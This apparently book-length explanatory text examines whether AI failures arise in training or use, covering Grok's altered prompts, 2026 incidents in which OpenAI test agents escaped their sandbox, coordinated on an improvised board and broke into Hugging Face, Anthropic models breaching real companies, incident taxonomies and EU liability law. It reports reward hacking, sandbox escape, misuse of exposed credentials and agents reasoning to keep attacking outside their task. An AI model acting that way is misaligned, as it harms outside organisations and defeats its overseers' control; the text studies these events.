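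### Grok's altered instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns X (formerly Twitter), runs the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to posts there. At 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, and Grok then repeatedly brought up a false claim about violence against white South Africans. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change was unauthorised and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts.

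If xAI's account is right, this was a performance-phase failure and needs little explanation. Most chatbots would repeat a claim if their operator directed them to, and training them to follow instructions is normally desirable. But Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust that month, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse, sometimes without provocation. This behaviour is harder to explain, partly because xAI changed Grok's instructions twice within a few days. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added two lines to the system prompt. One allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and the other instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software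 restored some discarded instructions. The worst posts appeared on 8 July. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day, and Grok stopped posting text replies in the afternoon.

Many people blamed the weekend's changes. Fortune (2025) reported on the morning of 8 July that users were accusing Grok of a rightward tilt, and linked this to the new instruction about the media. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) wrote that the abuse appeared to stem from the weekend update. xAI eventually gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company blamed the software update of 7 July, which had been live for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model played no part.

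According to xAI, three lines in the discarded instructions were harmful. They described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said it found these lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem disappears. It concluded that the lines had made Grok put engagement above its "core values" and reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

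A public thread is a bad place for such an instruction because the chatbot's reply becomes part of the text that it and others answer next. Suppose, as a crude model, that each message in a thread is m times as hostile as the one before it. After five further messages, hostility falls to about a third of its starting level if m is 0.8, but rises to about two and a half times that level if m is 1.2. An instruction that increases m only slightly can therefore turn a chatbot that calms arguments into one that inflames them, without changing its weights. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts also goaded Grok into worse statements.

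### Testing xAI's explanation

xAI's ablations are the right kind of evidence for its claim about the instructions, although it published no figures. If taking out the three lines stopped the abuse, then the lines were necessary for it, at least with that model. But none of them mentions Jews, Hitler or any other person or group. They could produce what Grok wrote only from a model that was disposed to interpret "engaging" or "like a human" in that way when it met a hostile post.

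The ablations cannot rule out the model as a cause, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose model A answers 0.1% of hostile posts with abuse under its old instructions and 5% under the new ones, while model B does so for 0.1% and 0.2%. Restoring A's old instructions reduces the abuse rate by 4.9 percentage points, so an engineer might blame the instructions. Keeping the new instructions but replacing A with B reduces it by 4.8 points, so another engineer might blame the model. Both comparisons are sound, and the two reductions add up to more than 5 points because the abuse depended on the instructions and the model together. xAI's published explanation includes only the first kind of comparison.

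GPT-4o offers a rough version of the missing comparison. Its system prompt had long told it to match the user's "vibe", which is close to Grok's instruction to reflect a post's tone, and OpenAI did not blame that instruction for the flattery. Similar instructions therefore seem to have been fairly harmless in GPT-4o but harmful in Grok. The difference may come from the models' training, the other two lines, or the setting, since ChatGPT's users mostly talk to it in private and Grok was answering quarrels on X.

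Outside experts mostly suspected a change in training. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that this was a more likely explanation than a system prompt, especially one that did not explicitly forbid Grok to say what Nazis would say. He said a company that relied on one prompt to prevent hate speech would be "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". But he spoke before xAI published its explanation and knew only of the line about political incorrectness.

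A person who had worked with Grok's models took a position between the two. According to Futurism, this person told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X seemed to lack some controls that developers usually add after the first large training run. If so, the fault lay in post-training, or in filters that xAI had left out. Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and instructions had probably both played a role.

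Other chatbots share this disposition with Grok. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because language models first learn from unfiltered internet text. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six leading models, including Grok. JNS reported that the group found gaps in how all six responded to antisemitic and extremist content. Most developers try to suppress such material in post-training, evidently with varying success.

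xAI's own earlier statements also sit awkwardly with its final one. X's first response, quoted in the same Engadget article as Messing, said that users' reports helped the company to update the model "where training could be improved". Musk then said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which describes a disposition, and later blamed what PC Gamer quotes as "a system prompt regression". These explanations can all be partly true. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, Grok's readiness to mirror hateful posts was a dormant fault, and the update of 7 July activated it. xAI was probably right about what changed that night, but it was wrong to treat this as proof that the model was sound.

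The explanation matters because it determines the repair. xAI removed the old instructions, reorganised the software around them and said it would block hate speech before Grok could post it. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, published while the company was preparing its next model, one expert predicted that a real repair would probably require retraining and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". Removing the instructions was enough to end the immediate incident, but it would not prevent another if different instructions brought out the same behaviour.

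### Grok 4 and its own past

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the abusive posts, and it soon showed a habit that no instruction explained. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the war in Gaza, it often searched X for Musk's posts and relied on what he had written. It did not do so when somebody asked for the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports Simon Willison's explanation, which is that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred that his views should guide its own.

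xAI largely confirmed this. It told Grok in a revised prompt to form its own view and disregard the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. It also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model" was in preparation. So in this case xAI accepted that a change to the instructions was a temporary measure against a disposition in the model, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

The earlier incident led to another problem in Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web. It found a widely shared joke about "MechaHitler", a name its predecessor had used for itself on 8 July, and gave that as its answer. One version's output had become another version's input without being used in training. xAI could delete the original posts, but people had already copied and discussed them online. This is a slower form of the feedback that occurs in a hostile thread. Restoring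 a chatbot's old weights and prompt may therefore not restore its old behaviour if it can search a web that has changed since.

### When learning continues after release

Continual learning, in the strict sense, means that a system keeps updating its weights from new data while people use it. GPT-4o did not work this way, although people often assume that chatbots do and the press described Tay that way. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, each involving new post-training and a round of tests. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that users would be able to give real-time feedback to influence their interactions. Such feedback could work by adding text to the conversation, and OpenAI did not suggest that individual clicks would immediately alter the weights.

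Many of the changes users notice involve no new weights. According to Anthropic, Claude Code got worse in spring 2026 after three separate changes in about six weeks, all of them to settings, software or instructions.

If a company retrained a chatbot every hour on its users' reactions, it would lose much of what helped OpenAI in April 2025. Testers would have little time to notice that a version felt wrong. The company could still save earlier weights, but it would have to work out which version was the last good one, and a gradual drift towards flattery might have no obvious starting point.

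The two-phase division assumes that learning ends before performance begins. That was true of the X-ray classifiers, whose weights were fixed before anyone tested them at a new hospital. With GPT-4o, learning and performance alternated, and use of one version supplied training data for the next. By xAI's account, Grok's behaviour changed overnight while its weights stayed fixed. If Tay learned as the press believed, its learning and performance happened at the same time. The same difficulty arises in liability law with products that keep learning after sale.

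One could keep the division by counting only changes to the weights as learning. Each version of a model would then have its own learning phase, and everything that happens through prompts, memory and retrieved text would belong to performance. This usefully separates failures that need retraining from those that may not. If every lasting change in behaviour counted as learning instead, a new learning phase would begin whenever a chatbot saved a user's correction, and the term would no longer distinguish much.

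Even the stricter definition works only if people know which weights were running when a failure occurred. OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for both the sycophantic update and the version it restored a few days later. Lambert wished the company had given the update an official identifier, and had to invent the name "GPT-4o-new" to write about it.

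## The 2026 agent incidents: harm during training and testing

Tay, GPT-4o and Grok misbehaved after their developers released them. In 2026, language models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still training or testing them. A badly trained model can therefore harm outsiders before its release, and its developers cannot count on having until then to find the fault. The two-phase division is based only on time, although it is natural to picture learning in a laboratory and performance in the world.

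In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The models ran as agents, meaning each copy operated a computer by itself, issuing commands and reading the results, in some cases for days.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The same day, METR, which measures models' time horizons, published an outside study with Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

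The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, the agent must use a given software flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous attacks. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

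OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. By the next day, some had exploited flaws in supporting software to reach the internet and improvised a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

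The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copied some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in with its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

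In the transcripts that METR read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These transcripts contradict an early Fortune article (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. A few agents refused to take part. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

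### What the two reports could examine

METR's evidence is independent but narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential details, and METR says no unexplained removal affected its conclusions. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs would help. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

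The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and described the agents' conduct too charitably. Their account of the main events is still fairly reliable because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. Their counts of the agents' motives are rougher. Only OpenAI has published evidence on the training and the internal alarms.

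### Four candidate causes

The reports suggest four causes, and OpenAI has responded to each of them differently:

| Candidate cause | When it arose | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewarded breaking the rules | Training runs in May and June | Score how a model does a task as well as whether it succeeds; reward it for stopping when a task is broken |
| Impossible tasks and a misunderstanding about scoring | Design of the test | Switch ExploitGym off |
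| Weak isolation | Before the test; agents were already exploiting it in May | Stricter sandboxes and tighter limits on network access |
| Late detection and slow response | Late May to 19 July | Monitor agents' written reasoning; pause a run if staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes |

The argument that training played a role rests on OpenAI's search of its old training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. This is reward hacking, and training would have made such behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents probed the surrounding computer systems more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but more serious kinds, such as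 sharing data, rose sharply.

These trends fit the explanation that training taught the model to break out, but they do not prove it. A model also finds more openings as it becomes more capable, so greater skill could explain some of the rise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's questions for a fuller inquiry include whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

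Agents running other OpenAI models also misbehaved. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in July, and on 19 July agents running a third OpenAI model used material left by earlier agents to regain control of part of OpenAI's own research network. METR's figure of 95% does not show that the research model was more prone to join in, because the figure depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

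The evidence about the test is stronger. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, since (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47. Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no solution, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw.

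Some of this difference would exist even if impossible tasks did not encourage cheating, because an agent that solves its task quickly stops and has less time to find the board. But in their written reasoning, the agents often give the impossible task as their excuse for going further. Impossible tasks are also only part of the explanation, since a model that reported a broken task and stopped would have done no harm in the same test.

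Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it right away because the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag, and the attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing.

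The reports differ over what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By that classification, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to separate.

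The disagreement affects which fixes would have helped. Hiding the solutions would have deterred agents that were looking for answers, but done little about agents that already had the answer and were trying to make it look legitimate. OpenAI's shorter account is closer to METR's view, since OpenAI says that in many cases assumptions about the scorer led agents to keep attacking days after they had found the correct flag.

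Weak isolation was necessary for the outside harm, because without a route to the internet the agents' cheating would have stayed inside OpenAI. The supporting software crashed on 4 July under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw.

The same weakness in the sandbox may also have affected the research model's weights, just as the mismatched inference engines affected weights in reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and leave one another messages, so training could have rewarded it for doing both.

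OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were again using an improvised board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The managers who dealt with the crash in July did not know about the board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed signs and failed to act on them, and the June alarm is a clear example of the latter.

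OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. No such monitor was running on these tests. The claim is plausible but somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour. Tests on future incidents of a different kind would be more informative. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and nobody did in June.

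OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products, without retraining it, could cut the attack rate more than a hundredfold. In the identity for error rates, this would count as a very large execution term. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model. It had locked away the research model's weights by 23 July, so it may have tested a different one. As with GPT-4o's repaired prompt, the result does not show where the tendency came from.

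In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but none of the three conditions was rare on its own. At least a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, the company had deliberately trained its models to be persistent, and agents had been leaving messages since May.

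### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's training runs in May

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The breaches took place between April and July, so Anthropic had overlooked the earliest for months.

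These were also tests, but the agents did not have to break out of them. Valverde (2026) explains in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left internet access switched on. The tests were supposed to take place in fictional environments, so a model could attack a real company while doing what looked like its assigned task. In this account, the main cause was a wrong setting, which is a standard cause of performance-phase failures.

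The wrong setting may not fully explain what happened. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, each behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Presumably everyone at Anthropic would have wanted a model to stop at that point. If one carried on after recognising a real target, the wrong setting would explain how it reached the target but not why it continued.

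Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's analysis, *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. This rate is a poor guide to how the models behave when they meet a real target, because the total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it came across a real target. The figures do show how much testing a developer now does, and that a very rare failure can still affect several organisations.

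Anthropic suspended its security tests, notified the organisations and tightened its controls. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that the company paused training and reorganised some of its work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold.

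OpenAI's agents had also tried to escape during training, two months before the July intrusion. On 8 May, by OpenAI's account, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet, and they used the message board to share their methods.

If an escape during training helps the agent earn a reward, the next adjustment of the weights makes another escape more likely, which does not happen during testing. Stopping a test ends the episode, but after a training run the developers also have to decide whether to keep the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it.

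### Harm before release

A car that Uber was testing had already killed somebody, but Uber had chosen to test it on a public road, where other people were obviously at risk. OpenAI, by contrast, had intended its agents to have no contact with anyone outside the test, and Hugging Face had no way of knowing that it was exposed to it.

In these incidents, the two phases did not occur in the settings usually associated with them. Strictly, the July intrusion belongs to the performance phase because the agents were doing a task after training, even though OpenAI had not released the main model. On 13 May, an agent in a training run, and therefore in the learning phase, had used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a missing file, so it was already using someone else's account on an outside service.

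Models can therefore now cause harm before deployment, but developers have tended to add protection at release. OpenAI's customers used models with filters, standing instructions and a second model that could review risky actions. The research model had none of these, although OpenAI had trained it for persistence and was testing its ability to attack computers. The model needed some safeguards during the test, which was supposed to show what safeguards a model would need later.

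One could reply that an agent with access to outside systems is already in use, whether or not it has been released. Hugging Face had to repair the same damage a released product would have caused. By this reasoning, the research model's deployment began when its agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the harm followed deployment, as in the ordinary picture. The reply also accounts for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use as a product while OpenAI treated it in its own tests as a model to be contained.

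This is a reasonable way to classify an incident afterwards, but it is less useful for preventing one. Companies schedule checks to run before deployment, but OpenAI could not have scheduled one before this deployment because it had not planned it. It did not discover until 20 July that its agents had been, in this sense, deployed for twelve days.

A stricter version would count an agent as deployed whenever it might be able to reach outside systems. That would give developers a date they could plan around, but it would cover a lot of training, such as the run of 13 May, which OpenAI had deliberately given some access to the web. Learning and performance would then overlap in many ordinary training runs, as they may have in Tay. OpenAI's new monitoring rule covers all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, so it does not depend on what counts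 as release.

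## How incident databases and liability law assign a phase

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running mostly on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it is debatable whether the harm came before or after deployment. People who classify AI incidents must answer this question for hundreds of cases, usually from press reports. Courts face a similar question when a manufacturer argues that its product was sound when it went on sale.

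### The MIT timing code

A prominent code for timing comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, who adapted it from Yampolskiy's matrix. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the ways AI might cause harm. They tried Yampolskiy's categories on a sample of these risks and revised them over three rounds. The resulting Causal Taxonomy records who or what causes a risk, whether the outcome was expected, and when the risk occurs. The timing code has three values:

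- pre-deployment, if the risk occurs before deployment;
- post-deployment, if it occurs after training and deployment;
- other, if it occurs both before and after deployment, or if its source gives no clear time.

Yampolskiy did not define deployment. Slattery and colleagues count a product as deployed when end users are using it, and not just its developers. By this definition, Uber's test car was still pre-deployment when it killed Elaine Herzberg, because only Uber's staff were operating it. OpenAI's research model was also pre-deployment when it attacked Hugging Face. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that joined the attack are harder to classify, because OpenAI's customers were using the same model at the time.

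Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the three values simplify how companies work, since developers now release, monitor, retrain and update their models in continuing cycles. The value "other" also combines risks that span both phases with descriptions too vague to assign to either.

### Why almost every incident is post-deployment

Slattery and colleagues could apply the taxonomy to 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, uses the same taxonomy for events that people have reported. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed a much more lopsided distribution:

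| Timing | Risks described in the 74 documents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 13% | 22 (2%) |
| Post-deployment | 62% | 958 (97%) |
| Other | 25% | 8 (1%) |

One way to measure how well a code separates cases is to pick two at random and ask how often their values differ. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the three values, the chance is

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

D is about 0.54 for the risks and about 0.06 for the incidents, so two random incidents would have the same timing code about 94% of the time. The imbalance appears in every year. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes charts of the coded incidents, no more than a few percent of any year's incidents were coded as occurring before deployment.

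The imbalance follows largely from what the database collects. An event qualifies if an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. When testers catch a faulty model, there is usually no harm and no press report. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin would not qualify, although their training went wrong. The 97% figure is therefore not evidence that few failures originate in training.

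Writers who list risks, unlike those who record incidents, can include biased training data before it has hurt anyone. Their percentages measure what they chose to write about, not how often each kind of harm happens. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a taxonomy designed for possible harms can be adapted to a record of actual ones. It seems that the timing code can be adapted, but that it then does little to distinguish one incident from another.

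### When harm occurs and where it comes from

MIT's descriptions of the timing code are inconsistent. In their full definition, Slattery and colleagues date a risk by the stage at which its source presents it "as occurring". Their example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability that results from a coding error. The vulnerability enters the system before release, but the harm comes later, when someone exploits it. Their example of a post-deployment risk is misuse, which is a harmful act rather than a hidden defect. They therefore date the first example by its fault and the second by the event that does the damage. Yampolskiy's matrix also mixes these two criteria.

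The other reading appears openly in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which describes the taxonomy as covering the stage of the AI lifecycle that "the harm stems from". The two readings give different answers for several of the cases already described:

| Case | When the harm occurred | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model missing two-thirds of cases | After deployment | Largely training, before deployment |
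| Thai words in Claude's English answers | After deployment | A faulty server configuration, after deployment |
| GPT-4o's flattery | After deployment | Training between two releases |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Before deployment of the main model | Possibly training, and also the design and isolation of the test |

These entries are inferences from the companies' and researchers' accounts, not codes from the database. GPT-4o is hard to classify even on the second reading, because the faulty training came before one version's release but long after the product's.

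The database's codes seem to follow the first reading. The AI Incident Database page listed 253 incidents under lack of capability or robustness and 115 under unfair discrimination or misrepresentation. Training data or training methods probably contributed to many of these. If the codes recorded where harm came from, the page would probably list far more than 22 pre-deployment incidents.

It is easy to date an incident by its harm, since a news report usually gives a date and mentions whether the public was using the system. Its origin would be more informative to an engineer, but someone would first have to find the cause, which took Anthropic's engineers weeks even with access to their own servers.

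### Two reviewers, eight models and ten incidents

A language model assigns MIT's codes to the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool, which sends all the reports on an incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model summarises them, chooses the codes and writes a short justification. The tool uses a separate request to rate how severe the harm was. In early spot-checks, Mylius found that roughly a fifth of the incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

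In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository published a pilot study that compared language models with expert reviewers. It used ten incidents, with one from each of MIT's seven risk domains (such as misinformation or discrimination) and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and classified the incidents separately, without outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. Eight models, including the one already in use, classified the same incidents from the same instructions.

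Each incident had three causal codes, for entity, intent and timing, making 30 ratings in all. Every model matched the consensus on these codes more often than the two reviewers had matched each other before their discussion. The reviewers agreed much less on severity. Their weighted kappa for it, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.31, a level usually called fair.

The comparison with the reviewers favors the models more than it appears to. Suppose two reviewers each independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, and discussion always leads them to the right answer. Before discussion, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of cases. A model that is also right 85% of the time matches their consensus in 85% of cases. This is more than ten points higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other,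 although the model is no more accurate than either of them.

The result also combines timing with the two harder codes. If the sample resembled the database, a model could get the timing of nearly every incident right by always answering "post-deployment". A random sample of ten incidents would have about an 80% chance of including none with the pre-deployment code, since (966/988)^10 ≈ 0.80. The pilot's sample was not random, but MIT chose it to cover the domains of risk rather than the phases.

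Ten incidents are also too few to measure high agreement precisely. Even if a model matched the consensus on the timing of all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement would reach down to 69%. The three codes for one incident depend on the same reports, so 30 ratings are less informative than 30 separate incidents would be.

The sample was small, but when the models assigned risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. After MIT rewrote the instructions, the best model matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement. But MIT had developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so it plans to check future versions on a separate set.

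A better test of the timing code would include many incidents that specialists had traced to training, and would ask reviewers separately when the harm happened and where it came from. Otherwise, reviewers and models might agree almost perfectly on when the harm happened, which is easier to judge, without establishing where it came from, which is more useful to know.

### Known and potential causes

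The AI Incident Database also hosts a taxonomy that deals with causes directly. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed labelling each incident with the system's goal, the methods its developers used and the technical causes of its failure. ("Open source" here means that the information is public.) Annotators mark each label as "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than not to be relevant. They must also link each label to passages in the reports and explain their choice.

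The available causes include distributional bias, which is usually a skew in the training data, and concept drift, another name for the kind of concept shift that changed what a fever meant in April 2020. An annotator who picks one of these is in effect assigning the failure to the learning phase or the performance phase, but can also pick both.

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the procedure with incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The software's goal, translation, is clear from the reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to see what methods they used, and asks specialists how such methods work and where they tend to fail. From this, the annotator infers the likely method and then the likely causes.

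If the annotator suspects that the training data contained too little colloquial Arabic but has no confirmation from Facebook or other direct evidence, they should mark that cause as potential. This keeps readers from mistaking a plausible explanation for the result of an investigation.

Pittaras and McGregor marked about 49% of the labels on their first 41 incidents as known and 51% as potential. The share of known causes is probably lower, because the 49% includes goals, which are nearly always obvious. An incident had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes, so if all the goals were known, only about 39% of the methods and causes were.

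Under this procedure, old guesses can influence new ones. If annotators attribute several early translation failures to biased data, the next annotator will find those labels when looking for similar cases and may choose the same cause. The database would then seem to contain growing evidence for an explanation that nobody had tested. Keeping the "potential" mark in any count of causes would reduce this risk.

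Annotators also interpret the same incident reports differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a different taxonomy, a classification of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The taxonomy's designers repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and questions, which reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because the annotators' cultural and personal experiences differed.

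The dates of an incident can also be uncertain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not establish when the algorithm's harmful components had entered the process. They also found it hard to say when the harm ended, since many children had gone into foster care. An incident that lasts for years may involve several versions of a system, and the cause of failure in one version may not apply to the next.

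Paeth and colleagues distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. Facebook's training method for its translation model was unavailable to the database's editors, though Facebook could in principle have told them. If a company has lost its logs, or never recorded its system's inputs and outputs, that information is unattainable, and a legal duty to report incidents could not recover it.

### Who pays when a defect arises after sale

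An incident database can leave a cause marked as potential, but a court has to decide the claim. In product liability law, when a defect arose can determine whether the manufacturer pays. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

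A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product, or that the defect arose later. For example, if a manufacturer sells a sound ladder and the owner leaves it in a damp shed until a rung rusts through, the manufacturer is not liable because the defect arose after the sale. If the same rule applied to all software, a developer could often escape liability for performance-phase failures by showing that its model had been sound on release.

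Article 11 of the directive mostly closes off that escape. The manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect is due to any of the following, as long as it is within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a related digital service that the product needs in order to work;
- a lack of updates necessary to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

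A manufacturer's control over a product includes supplying updates or agreeing to someone else's modifications. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that a product should count as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through another company. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would normally meet this condition.

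If a serving fault like Anthropic's made a diagnostic program give wrong advice and a patient was harmed, the developer could not avoid liability by proving that training had gone well, because the faulty software was under its control. Distribution shift would often lead to the same result. If a new disease made a diagnostic model unsafe and the developer failed to supply a necessary update, the model's good performance in its first year would be no defence.

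The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them, but does not have to show whether the defect came from the weights, the server or a setting. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the connection, a court must presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include records that an outside annotator would never see.

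A court also does not have to divide a patient's compensation between phases. If a badly trained model and a hospital's careless use of it together harm a patient, the hospital's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. This rule avoids the difficulty of dividing responsibility that arose with the Uber crash.

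Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use solely for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover its costs from OpenAI.

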